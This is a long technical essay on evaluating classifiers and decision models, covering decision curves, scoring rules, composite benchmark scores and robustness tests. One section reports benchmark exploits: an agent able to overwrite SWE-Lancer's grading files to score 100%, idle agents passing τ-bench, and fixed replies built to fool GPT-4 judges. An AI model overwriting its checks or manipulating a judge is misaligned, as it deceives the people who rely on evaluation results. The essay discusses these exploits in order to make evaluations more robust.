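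Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, compared models with both constant policies, treating everybody and treating nobody. They wanted a method that reflected the consequences of decisions but needed no data beyond the test set. They reasoned that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs false positives against false negatives. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit at every reasonable threshold, alongside a line for each constant policy. They tried it on models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

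These are points on the decision curves for the message filters:

| Threshold | False alarms per miss | Two-score filter | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.062 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 0.054 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.034 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | −0.800 | 0 |

The constant filter blocks everything at thresholds below 0.10 and nothing above, so its curve matches the higher of the two reference lines at every threshold. The two-score filter's curve is above both lines at thresholds between 0.033 and 0.45, so the filter is useful to anyone who thinks a miss is between 1.2 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm.

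The shifted filter blocks everything at every threshold in the table. At thresholds above 0.10, it is worse than having no filter, even though its AUC is 0.811.

A decision curve can also settle cases where other measures disagree. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* mentions two models for predicting prostate cancer. One had the higher AUC (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. AUC and calibration are in different units, so neither shows whether the better ranking makes up for the less accurate probabilities. Net benefit puts both effects on one scale.

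Net benefit evaluates a classifier at one threshold at a time. A filter with scores of 0.20 and 0.15 instead of 0.45 and 0.033 would make the same decisions at a threshold of 1/6 and so have the same net benefit there, but at 0.30 it would block nothing. An operator who expects the harm from a miss to change should therefore look at the curve across all the relevant thresholds.

### Which measures a medical review recommends

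In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for models that predict a medical condition. They checked whether each measure is proper, as log loss and the Brier score are, and whether it either describes statistical performance alone or takes the costs of errors into account correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures have both properties, 14 have one, and only F1 has neither.

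They recommend reporting four things:

- AUC,
- a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency for each predicted probability,
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of usefulness, and
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

Poor discrimination suggests that a model needs better predictors. Poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment, and may also mean that the researchers have misunderstood the setting in which they are testing the model. Net benefit shows doctors and patients whether the model leads to better decisions. According to the review, the Brier score and log loss are less informative than separate results for discrimination and calibration, but are useful for comparing models on the same data.

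Four results would expose the constant filter. Its AUC is 0.5, its decision curve never leaves the reference lines, its predicted probabilities are the same for harmful and harmless messages, and its calibration plot is a single point. The calibration error alone would not expose it, because that error is zero.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, missing a malignant tumour counts as nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery. The model identified 414 malignant tumours, missed 20 and classified 164 benign tumours as malignant.

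The model's net benefit at that threshold was 0.44 and its AUC was 0.91, but giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. This constant policy does well because almost half of the tumours were malignant and a missed malignancy counts nine times as much as an unnecessary advanced operation. The model's cost is 20 × 9 + 164 = 344, and the cost of operating on everyone is 460, the number of benign tumours, which gives a normalised cost of 0.75. The model is clearly useful, since it would spare 296 women unnecessary advanced surgery while missing 20 malignancies, but a net benefit of 0.44 alone doesn't show how much of it is due to the model.

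ADNEX had underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Recalibrating it improved log loss and the Brier score, but made most of the summary measures of classification, including accuracy and F1, noticeably worse at the 10% threshold. Anyone judging the recalibration by accuracy would have rejected it. Accuracy counts a missed malignancy and a false alarm equally, even though using a 10% threshold means treating a missed malignancy as worse.

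### Common measures as averages over prices

Every measure of decisions implicitly weights misses against false alarms, even if nobody chose the weights. Ferrer shows that accuracy weights all errors equally, while balanced accuracy weights errors on each class in inverse proportion to the size of that class. For the 1,000 messages, balanced accuracy therefore treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

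The Matthews correlation is close to balanced accuracy but also rewards systems for choosing one class more often than the other, which Ferrer sees no reason to do. In Ferrer's example with 500 cases in each class, a system with 125 errors of each kind has a Matthews correlation of 0.50. A system with 250 errors of one kind and none of the other has the same balanced accuracy but a Matthews correlation of 0.58.

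Measures of scores and probabilities correspond to averages over many prices. The random-threshold method of Plaud and colleagues shows this for the Brier score. It draws *t* evenly between 0 and 1 and charges 2(1 − *t*) for a miss and 2*t* for a false alarm, prices for which *t* is the right threshold. If a harmful message has a predicted probability *p*, the filter misses it whenever *t* is above *p*, so the average cost is

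∫ from *p* to 1 of 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)²,

which is the Brier score for that message. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that other familiar measures follow from the same average over prices if the operator sets the threshold differently. A threshold that stays fixed whatever the price leads to accuracy. If the operator instead flags a share of cases that matches the price, using only the ranking, the average cost depends on AUC. If the operator always finds the best threshold for the price, what remains is the Brier score after perfect recalibration, or uncertainty minus discrimination.

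On one dataset, model A has the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67) and model B has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The table gives the average cost.

| How the operator sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to the price, taking scores as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By rank, flagging a share that matches the price | 0.188 | 0.248 |

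Using Model A's scores by rank gives the lowest cost of all six combinations, and using them with the default threshold gives the highest. Which model is better therefore depends on how the scores will be used.

Weighting all thresholds equally is also a strange assumption for most applications. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 0.5, where blocking a harmless message is worse than missing a harmful one. Flores and colleagues note that every proper scoring rule is an average over thresholds, with its own weights. Log loss gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, so a single overconfident error can increase it sharply.

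They propose averaging only over a range that could occur in practice. They use a range of base rates, but a range of thresholds also works. If the operator of the message filter is sure only that the right threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.30, the two-score filter's average cost over that range is 0.50 times the constant filter's. Over the full range, which gives the Brier score, the ratio is 0.74. The Brier score thus makes the filter look less useful than it is, because it includes many thresholds at which no filter this weak could help.

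### Running a constant responder through the whole evaluation

All these calculations assume that the list of predictions and outcomes is sound. Faulty scoring software or a badly designed task can give a constant answer a high score, as in the financial tests that recorded every unreadable answer as "No". An easy way to check is to run a system that always gives the same response through the complete evaluation, including the software that reads and grades the answers.

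*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a booking database. It found a serious case in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Some of τ-bench's tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database as it was.

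An agent that does nothing can pass impossible tasks because it leaves the database unchanged. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable language model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent may still have passed many tasks that require real work, but its overall score doesn't show whether it did. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would have shown this, since an agent that does nothing passes none of the possible ones.

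Other tests had similar gaps. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes some questions that have no answer, and the language model grading the replies accepted an empty reply. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100% without solving anything. Seven of the ten benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant ability or fail despite having it, and seven had unreliable grading. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for developers based on their findings, which includes comparisons with suitable baselines.

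Several groups have since repaired parts of τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) introduced a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, after finding contradictory booking rules and ambiguous instructions. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists a version with only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with known faults. The maintainers marked the original as outdated and released a successor with corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* reports more than 75 fixes.

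Correcting the tasks may not stop an idle agent from passing, because an unchanged database is the right result when the rules forbid a request. To fail the idle agent on these tasks, a benchmark also has to check that an agent looked up the booking and refused for the right reason. Anyone who uses a corrected version can run the idle agent again to see whether it still passes.

Tests in which a language model compares written answers have a different weakness. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that gave the same reply to every instruction. The reply answered none of them, but the researchers had designed it to confuse the judge, a version of GPT-4. They assumed that a cheater would not know the test instructions, so they developed the reply using other, public ones.

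| Benchmark | Instructions | Fixed reply | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's developers added an adjustment for length to make the test harder to manipulate, but it raised the fixed reply's win rate because the reply was short. Without the adjustment, the reply's win rate was 76.9%. Zheng and colleagues called for defences against this kind of cheating.

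Fixed replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A developer who had tested the benchmark only with harmless constants like these would have concluded that it was safe. When a language model does the grading, the test needs at least one constant designed to fool the model.

Some developers now publish such a test with their benchmark. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks across several online services, includes an agent that makes no tool calls and ends with one fixed, uninformative reply. That agent passed none of the 397 tasks.

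## Combining several criteria into one choice of model

An operator who has measured quality, calibration, speed and price still has to choose a model, and the most accurate one is rarely the cheapest. Four common methods turn several scores into one choice. A constant classifier can remain a candidate under any of them if the criteria are badly set up, because it is fast, cheap and often well calibrated.

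### Four methods

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Gains on one criterion therefore make up for losses on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a model that loses ten points on accuracy and gains ten on price has the same average as before.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the root that matches their number, such as the fourth root for four scores. Only proportional changes count, so a fall from 20 to 10 on one criterion lowers the result as much as a fall from 100 to 50 on another. A score of 0 on any criterion makes the result 0.

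The weighted average and the geometric mean treat lopsided models differently. Suppose one model scores 100 for quality and 0 for price, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. No set of weights makes the third model win on a weighted average, because one of the other two always gets at least 50. The geometric mean gives the three models 0, 0 and 45, so the third wins. A constant classifier scores like the second model, so a weighted average can rank it above a balanced one.

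With the third method, the operator sets a limit on every criterion but one, discards the models that miss a limit, and picks the best of the rest on the remaining criterion. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his machine learning courses, recommends this method and calls the remaining criterion the optimising metric. Its advantage is that people can usually agree on a limit, such as 100 ms for an answer, while few could say how many milliseconds one point of accuracy is worth. The drawback is that a model taking 101 ms is discarded however good it is otherwise, and one taking 10 ms gets no credit for being 90 ms under the limit.

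The operator's criteria determine which message filter is selected. If the operator asks for the fastest filter with an accuracy of at least 85% and a calibration error below 0.05, the constant filter is selected. It is also selected if the operator asks for the most accurate filter that answers within 100 ms, because its accuracy is 90%, against 88.4% for the two-score filter at a threshold of 0.30. The two-score filter is selected only if the operator optimises a measure such as a weighted count of errors, with a miss counting as five false alarms.

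Limits can also rule out every option. *ThinkJev* (2026), which gets both quick and slowly reasoned answers from the same open language model, set a limit of 5% on the error rate of quick answers. A model with 27 billion parameters could answer 24.5% of the decisions quickly within that limit and one with 4 billion could answer 6.5%, but one with 9 billion could answer none. No model met a second target, which was to use slow reasoning on at most half of the decisions.

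The fourth method rules out some models but doesn't choose among the rest. A model belongs to the Pareto set if no other model is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the two-score filter and the shifted filter are equally fast and cheap, the shifted filter drops out, because the two-score filter ranks messages just as well and is better calibrated. The constant filter stays in, since nothing is faster or cheaper. To remove it, the operator has to set a minimum quality, for example by requiring that a filter's errors cost clearly less than those of the best constant decision. No constant classifier can pass that test, except by luck on a small sample.

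A Pareto set is easy to read when there are only two criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) plots the quality scores of decision models against their prices, and three of the models in the Pareto set cost $14, $68 and $102 per million tasks. A buyer can compare the models in order of price and decide when the extra quality stops being worth the money. A free program that always gives the same answer would also be in the set, at the lowest price.

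### JevBench and its zero points

Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) presents JevBench, which combines four equally weighted scores using the geometric mean. Version 1.2, scored on September 20, 2026, ran 21 systems on 534 decisions and gave each a score from 0 to 100 for Intelligence, Calibration, Speed and Cost, where a high Cost score means a low price. The table shows five of the systems and a hypothetical constant classifier with perfect scores on everything except Intelligence. The averages are calculated from the rounded scores, and the geometric means of the five real systems are the published ones.

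| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| SemIf | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| Laya | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 73.3 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 70.5 | 57.8 |
| Constant classifier | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | 0 |

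For Jev, the fourth root of 90 × 83 × 83 × 52 is 75.4. For DeepSeek, the rounded scores give 58.1, slightly above the published 57.8, presumably because of the rounding. DeepSeek has nearly the best Intelligence and the best Calibration of these five systems, but its Cost score of 17 lowers it to 15th out of 17.

On a plain average, the constant classifier would come fourth, ahead of 14 of the 17 ranked systems. It comes last on the geometric mean, but only because its Intelligence score is 0. Whether a real constant classifier would score 0 depends on how the benchmark calculates Intelligence.

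JevBench divides its decisions into four tiers, called easy, standard, judge and hard, which make up 14%, 28%, 28% and 30% of the Intelligence score. Jev got 100.0%, 99.0%, 94.5% and 74.1% of them right, and

0.14 × 100.0 + 0.28 × 99.0 + 0.28 × 94.5 + 0.30 × 74.1 = 90.4,

exactly its Intelligence score. So Intelligence appears to be plain accuracy, with no correction for guessing. According to *Dyad* (2026), which used part of the benchmark to test another decision model, the tasks include choices between categories, yes/no judgements and ratings. One fixed answer would be right on a fair number of these.

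Suppose the constant classifier was right on half of the judge tier and a quarter of the rest. Its Intelligence score would be 32, and with perfect scores on the other measures its total would be 75.2, second only to Jev. At 33% accuracy it would be first. Assuming perfect scores slightly favours the constant classifier, since no system in the run scored 100 for Speed or Cost. With 90 on both, it would need 40% accuracy to beat Jev.

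The remedy is to move the zero point by scoring one minus the normalised error rate and setting negative values to 0. On a tier of yes/no questions where both answers are equally common, Jev's 94.5% would become 89% and a constant answer's 50% would become 0.

Even then, the constant classifier would not get a total of exactly 0. One system that did not finish the run has scores of 75, 92, 61 and 0, but its total is 25.5, which is the result of replacing the 0 with a 1. The same replacement reproduces the totals of two other unfinished runs. With a floor of 1 for Intelligence, the constant classifier would get 32, which is still below the lowest total in the ranking, 53.0.

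A note on the fifth-placed system, open-alternative-jev, shows that the problem isn't only hypothetical. On the yes/no questions about whether an answer is good, the system was right 72% of the time with the options in one order and 21% with the order reversed. The average, 46.5%, is slightly worse than chance. If these questions make up the whole judge tier, using the average would lower the system's Intelligence score from 76 to about 69, but its total only from 69.8 to about 68. It would still be in the top half of the table, even though it may have learned nothing about the questions that determine more than a quarter of the Intelligence score.

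The Pareto set does little to narrow the choice on JevBench. At least 11 of the 17 ranked systems belong to it, including one with an Intelligence of 54, because with four criteria a system can easily be better than each of its rivals at something. Setting limits does select a single system, but the choice depends on the limit. The most accurate ranked system is djev if the price must stay below $0.03 per 1,000 decisions, Jev below $0.10, and GPT-5.6 Luna below $0.25.

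### The price of an error hidden in a composite

Every composite score sets how much of a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, even if nobody chose that trade-off deliberately. Readers can work out the trade-off in JevBench from the published results. Its Cost scores closely fit a rule that gives 100 points to a price of $0.001 per 1,000 decisions and subtracts 30 for each tenfold increase, so the score reaches 0 at about $2.15.

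A version of Jev at a tenth of the price would therefore have a Cost score of 82 instead of 52. It could then be right 57% of the time instead of 90% and still match Jev's total score. Per 1,000 decisions, its users would save 3.6 cents and get about 330 more wrong answers, so this scoring makes avoiding an error worth about a hundredth of a cent.

Few operators would accept that rate. They can compare models by adding the price of the decisions to the cost of the errors, and adjust the comparison to their own case. The table makes this comparison for 1,000 decisions in JevBench's mix of tiers, assuming that all errors are equally bad and that delay doesn't matter. The constant classifier is free and is right 33% of the time.

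| System | Errors | Price | Total if an error costs $0.0001 | $0.001 | $0.01 | $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | 670 | $0 | $0.067 | $0.67 | $6.70 | $670 |
| Laya | 370 | $0.003 | $0.040 | $0.37 | $3.70 | $370 |
| SemIf | 140 | $0.022 | $0.036 | $0.16 | $1.42 | $140 |
| Jev | 96 | $0.040 | $0.050 | $0.14 | $1.00 | $96 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 | $0.242 | $0.245 | $0.27 | $0.56 | $32 |
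| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40 | $0.594 | $0.598 | $0.63 | $0.99 | $41 |

GPT-5.6 Luna ranks 11th on JevBench, but its total cost is lower than Jev's when an error costs more than about a third of a cent. The constant classifier has a lower total cost than the other five only if an error costs less than a thousandth of a cent. Unlike the geometric mean, this calculation needs no correction for guessing, because each wrong answer adds to the constant classifier's total cost.

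JevBench also lets readers choose other weights, but the two approaches still differ. With 60% of the weight on Intelligence and 20% each on Speed and Cost, djev scores about 82 and GPT-5.6 Luna about 73, although djev makes nearly four times as many errors. The scores are multiplied together, so a low Cost score still pulls down the total.

Rankings depend on the criteria as well as the weights. *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a Korean forum post about open alternatives to Jev, compares JevBench with a Hugging Face leaderboard that scores 70 models on 38 benchmarks. In early October, no open model had beaten Jev on that leaderboard, though the closest scored 57.44 to Jev's 57.91. On JevBench, which also counts speed and cost, Jev had by then fallen to third with 72.1, behind Cygnet (73.7) and Winnow-12B (73.2).

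### Raising the score without improving the model

A service called classifier.dev scored 84.8 on JevBench, more than nine points above Jev, although by its own account its fast tier is Jev. Almost all the difference comes from price. Jev charges by input length, which works out to about $0.040 per 1,000 decisions. The service charges $20 a month for up to 200,000 decisions a day, or $0.0033 per 1,000 for a customer who uses all of them. Giving Jev the service's Cost score of 84 and changing nothing else would raise Jev's total to 85.

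A customer who made only 10,000 decisions a day would pay $0.067 per 1,000, more than Jev charges. At that price, the service's total would be about 73, behind Jev's. Benchmark Heaven shows the result but leaves the service out of the ranking because the same model would otherwise appear twice. There is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate the benchmark, but a developer could do so in the same way.

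An even simpler one is to announce a lower price. The third-placed system, djev, was a free preview when Benchmark Heaven tested it, so its Cost score is based on a price that nobody had paid yet. Cutting that price by about a quarter would have put djev in first place. Speed also involves an assumption, because Benchmark Heaven doubles the measured latency of systems without a production service to imitate a normal load. The rank of those systems therefore depends partly on whether doubling is right.

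Developers can also tune a model to questions they have seen. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis raised the share of private data from 25% to 45% in the second version of its Decision Index, a weighted average of six tests of decision models. It keeps price out of the index, so a discount cannot raise a model's score. It also dropped a test on which too many models scored near the maximum.

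One of the new tests requires a model to extract facts and make decisions from a document, and counts the document as correct only if all 15 answers are right. A model that always gives the same answers has practically no chance of passing. Another test rewords or negates questions, or reorders their options, and measures how consistent the model's probabilities are. A model that always gave every option the same probability would be perfectly consistent, so this test is useful only alongside others that check whether the answers are right.

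On the new index, too, an uninformative model could score well above zero. Each question is worth 0 to 100 points. Right answers earn more than 50 and wrong answers less, and the distance from 50 depends on the model's confidence. If the points change smoothly with confidence, a model that answered everything with the lowest possible confidence would get close to 50 per question, right or wrong. The leading models score 73, so they would be only about 23 points ahead of such a model. The details page for the Artificial Analysis index lists the same six tests for version 2.1, so to interpret those scores, readers need to know what an uninformative model would score on each test.

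### Whether one measure is enough

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) argue in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* that the only acceptable way to compare classifiers is to add up the actual gains and losses from their decisions. They call these gains and losses utilities. Ferrer's normalised expected cost is based on the same idea.

They illustrate this with a factory that makes equal numbers of long-lasting and short-lived components. A classifier decides which device each component goes into. A short-lived component earns 165 in the right device and loses 335 in the wrong one, while a long-lasting component earns 15 or loses 35. The developers have two classifiers, A and B, and B scores better on six of seven common measures, including accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation. But when the factory tries them out, A earns 3.5 per component and B loses 3.5.

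The example is even better than its authors make it, because both classifiers are worse than no classifier at all. The last two rows of this table add the constant policies:

| Policy | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Average gain per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.62 | 0.24 | 3.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.75 | 0.51 | −3.5 |
| Treat all as long-lasting | 0.50 | 0 | −160 |
| Treat all as short-lived | 0.50 | 0 | 65 |

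Treating every component as short-lived avoids the loss of 335, and the mistakes it makes cost little. A perfect classifier would earn 90 per component. The best constant policy falls short of that by 25, A by 86.5 and B by 93.5, so A and B have normalised costs of 3.5 and 3.7. The components' features may still be useful, since the factory could treat a component as short-lived whenever the probability that it is short-lived exceeds 1/11. But a manager who compared only A with B, even in money, would have picked A, which earns 61.5 less per component than ignoring the features.

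This supports using real costs and always including the constants. It is also evidence against a quality floor based on accuracy or correlation, which would have removed the best of the four policies. A floor based on the cost of errors doesn't have this problem.

Nobody knows the utilities exactly, but Dyrland and colleagues report that an evaluation with utilities wrong by as much as 20% of the largest one still ranks more pairs of classifiers correctly than the common measures do. This result covers many pairs, and a particular pair can be more sensitive to such errors. In their second version of the factory, a long-lasting component earns 45 instead of 15, or loses 65 instead of 35. These changes are only 9% of the largest loss, but they reverse the order of the two classifiers, with B now earning 7.3 and A 4.7. Treating every component as short-lived earns 50, still far more than either.

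A harder objection is that the same error can matter more to one user than to another. The company that sells a filter doesn't know whether a customer will use it on a children's site or a forum for security researchers. Even a single operator may have to weigh what it spends on moderators' time against the harm to people who receive threats the filter misses. Someone has to decide how much that harm counts, because no formula can determine it.

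Supporters of a single measure can answer that reporting ten numbers instead of one doesn't remove this decision. Anyone who uses the ten numbers to pick a model still weighs them, but without saying how. Choosing the model that wins on most measures doesn't solve the problem either, as six of the seven measures in the factory example show.

People who recommend several measures usually have tasks in mind besides choosing one model. *Metrics Reloaded*, a guide to validating medical image analysis, recommends choosing a set of measures to suit the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) calls for judging decision models on accuracy, calibration, latency, cost and robustness together, and notes that most existing benchmarks cover only accuracy.

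*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 early papers on these models and explains why one set of measures doesn't fit all uses. When a model replaces one step in a fixed program, the question is whether it does the step equally well in less time or for less money. When it controls an agent, each decision affects the next, so accuracy per decision is a poor measure of whether the agent finishes its task. When researchers use it to label data for a study, systematic errors can distort the findings even if overall accuracy is high.

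The evaluation also depends on where uncertain cases go. If they go to a stronger model, Tang and Zheng recommend comparing the classifier with a cheap language model that passes cases on in the same way. If they go to people, the evaluation needs calibration results on separate data and a limit on how many cases those people can review.

Developers need separate results for calibration and discrimination to decide whether to recalibrate a model or replace it. In principle, they could combine all of this into a single total, including the moderators' time, the delay and the consequences of a failed agent run. But they could not use that total to make this decision or to detect a shortcut such as the forum footer.

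Expected cost is a strong criterion for choosing between working models when an operator can put even a rough price on errors. A publisher that tests models for thousands of users can't price errors for each of them, but it can publish the counts of each kind of error, the price per decision, the latency and the results of the best constant answer. Each user can then calculate the expected cost using their own costs.

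## Deployment tests: what joint evaluation found in decision models and safety filters

Error counts hold only for the test that produced them. An operator may phrase the instructions differently, offer other options, receive a different mix of messages or serve people the test hardly covered. Evaluators can find out how much this matters by changing one thing at a time:

| What changes | What to measure | Failure it can reveal |
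|---|---|---|
| The wording of the instruction, but not its meaning | Range of accuracy, share of answers that change | Answers depend on phrasing, not on the rule |
| The order of the options | How often the model picks each position | Choosing by position |
| The number of options, or whether the right one is among them | Accuracy, share of "none of the above" answers | Losing track of long lists, or always picking something |
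| The share of cases in each class | Accuracy and average probability at each base rate | Predictions stuck near one base rate |
| The subject area | Score on new material compared with familiar material | Tuning to well-known tests |
| Nothing, but results are split by class or group | Error rate and calibration in each | A good average that hides a class the model gets wrong |

As with the consistency test in the Artificial Analysis index, a constant classifier would pass the first check perfectly.

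### What TypeSafe claims for Jev

Researchers have recently applied many of these checks to decision models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, introduced the format that many of these models use. A program sends Jev a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of answers: yes or no, up to 255 named options, or a scale of two to ten levels. Jev returns a probability for every answer, and the program can act on these probabilities directly.

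TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev is about as intelligent as existing language models on such tasks and a hundred times faster and more efficient. The stated response time is 70 to 500 ms, and the price is $0.042 per million input tokens (short pieces of text); output is free. Almeida also claims that Jev gives similar answers to similar inputs and that its probabilities are calibrated, which the announcement explains as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". That explanation describes ranking, which is a weaker property than calibration. The shifted filter, whose probabilities are far too high, would satisfy it.

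### One rule in several wordings

In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) wrote seven programs that generate test cases and work out the correct answers from a stated rule. The cases include support tickets, phishing emails, server logs, company policies and requests to an AI assistant. Because the programs produce fresh cases, no model can have seen them in training. Nine groups of tests examine calibration, rewording, longer lists of options, base rates and the cost of decisions, among other things. The researchers ran them on Jev 1.13, two versions of Laya and three sizes of Kev, a family of open decision models. Testing Jev cost about $5.

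The most revealing question was what priority, from 0 to 4, a ticket should get. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only asks a question, 1 if the customer wants something done, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. An angry customer adds 1, and so does a gold or enterprise account. A ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants an email address changed therefore gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each model scored the same 500 tickets once with the rule's original wording and once with each of five paraphrases.

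| Model | Median accuracy | Range over wordings | Calibration error ratio | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 87.4% | 70.8–94.6% | 2.2 | 80% |
| Kev-9B | 56.5% | 47.6–66.0% | 2.8 | 20% |
| Kev-4B | 44.6% | 38.2–52.8% | 2.8 | 8% |
| Laya (typed decisions) | 38.3% | 34.7–41.2% | 1.3 | 0% |
| Laya (English) | 34.3% | 22.0–37.2% | 3.3 | 0% |
| Kev-0.8B | 28.2% | 23.6–35.8% | 2.7 | 0% |
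| Most common answer | 33.8% | none | – | – |

Rewording the same rule changed Jev's accuracy by 24 points, twice the gap between the two larger Kev models. An evaluator who tried only one wording could have reported 71% or 95%. Three other wordings, written to mislead, lowered Jev's accuracy further. One of them included the claim that most tickets are routine and that 1 is the typical answer.

The calibration column corrects for the ECE that even a perfectly calibrated model has on a finite test. Sharma and colleagues estimate this baseline by drawing random outcomes from the model's confidences, then divide the measured ECE by it. A ratio of about 1 means no sign of miscalibration. The typed-decisions version of Laya has the lowest ratio and the narrowest range across wordings, so it would rank first on calibration and stability, but it is only 4.5 points more accurate than always giving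 the most common answer.

DistilBERT, a small older classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained on tickets from the same generator, classified every ticket correctly under every wording of the rule. Its input is only the ticket, not the rule, so rewording the rule cannot affect it. The perfect score shows that the labels can be learned, but also that the tickets, which come from only 15 templates, are more regular than real ones. An operator who changed the rule would have to retrain DistilBERT, while a decision model needs only a new instruction.

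Negating a question is a harsher test. The English version of Laya was right 84% of the time about whether a customer was angry. When asked instead whether the customer was calm and not expressing anger, it was right 19% of the time, because it mostly answered as if the question had not changed. A test set with one fixed question cannot reveal that a model largely ignores the question. Jev handled this negation without error, but on phishing emails, asking "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" cut its accuracy from 99% to 76%.

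### More options, other base rates and separate classes

Reordering the options had a small effect on Jev. With six options in random order, it chose the first option 17.9% of the time, against the 16.7% expected by chance. Laya chose the first option 22–23% of the time.

Adding options made a larger difference. Jev picked the one relevant passage out of 255 without error and with almost no delay. The two larger Kev models were nearly as accurate but took several seconds, and Laya's accuracy fell close to zero before the list reached 100 passages. Laya also cuts off long texts and still returns an answer, with no warning to the program using it that the end of the text was missing.

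In another test, the evaluators removed the correct department from the options for 54 tickets and offered "none of the above" instead. The English version of Laya chose it every time and the Kev models at least 93% of the time. Jev, the most accurate model, was the worst at recognising that no department fitted, choosing "none of the above" only 56% of the time. Rafe and Das's study of automated gates found a similar problem with requests without an intent.

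Sharma and colleagues changed the base rate by resampling the tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% of customers were angry. Jev classified every customer correctly each time. The accuracy of Laya's English version fell from 92% to 77% and then 60%, and its average predicted probability of anger rose only from 14% to 36%. These accuracies are roughly what a model would score if it recognised nearly all calm customers and about half of the angry ones. Accuracy falls because angry customers make up more of the sample, not because the model gets worse at recognising them. In the original tickets, 71% of customers were calm, so a median accuracy of 86.5% hid the problem. Separate results for calm and angry customers would have shown it without resampling.

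Splitting the results also explains Jev's weakest score outside the ticket and phishing tests. Jev was right 75% of the time when asked how serious a policy violation was. It rated a third of the violations as "no violation", although it had just correctly identified them as violations. About 70% of requests broke a rule, so this contradiction accounts for nearly all the errors. A program could catch it by comparing the two answers.

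### When acting on the probabilities costs more

Jev was underconfident on all six ticket and phishing questions, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. It was overconfident when classifying the intent behind requests to an AI assistant. The English version of Laya was underconfident about which team owned a server fault and overconfident about the fault's severity. A single confidence correction for the whole model would therefore help on some questions and hurt on others. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers have to correct the confidence for each question separately.

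Miscalibration raises costs when a program uses a model's probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If the probabilities are calibrated, choosing this way costs no more on average than acting on the model's top answer. The table shows the actual cost per 10,000 decisions.

| Question | Model | Using the top answer | Using the probabilities | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
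| Priority | Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 | 12,120 |
| Priority | Kev-9B | 4,780 | 7,960 | 12,120 |
| Priority | Kev-4B | 8,980 | 5,000 | 12,120 |
| Anger | Kev-0.8B | 70 | 3,560 | 3,560 |
| Phishing | Jev | 3,200 | 4,820 | 4,860 |
| Phishing | Kev-9B | 48,800 | 4,860 | 4,860 |
| Phishing | Laya (English) | 49,240 | 3,820 | 4,860 |

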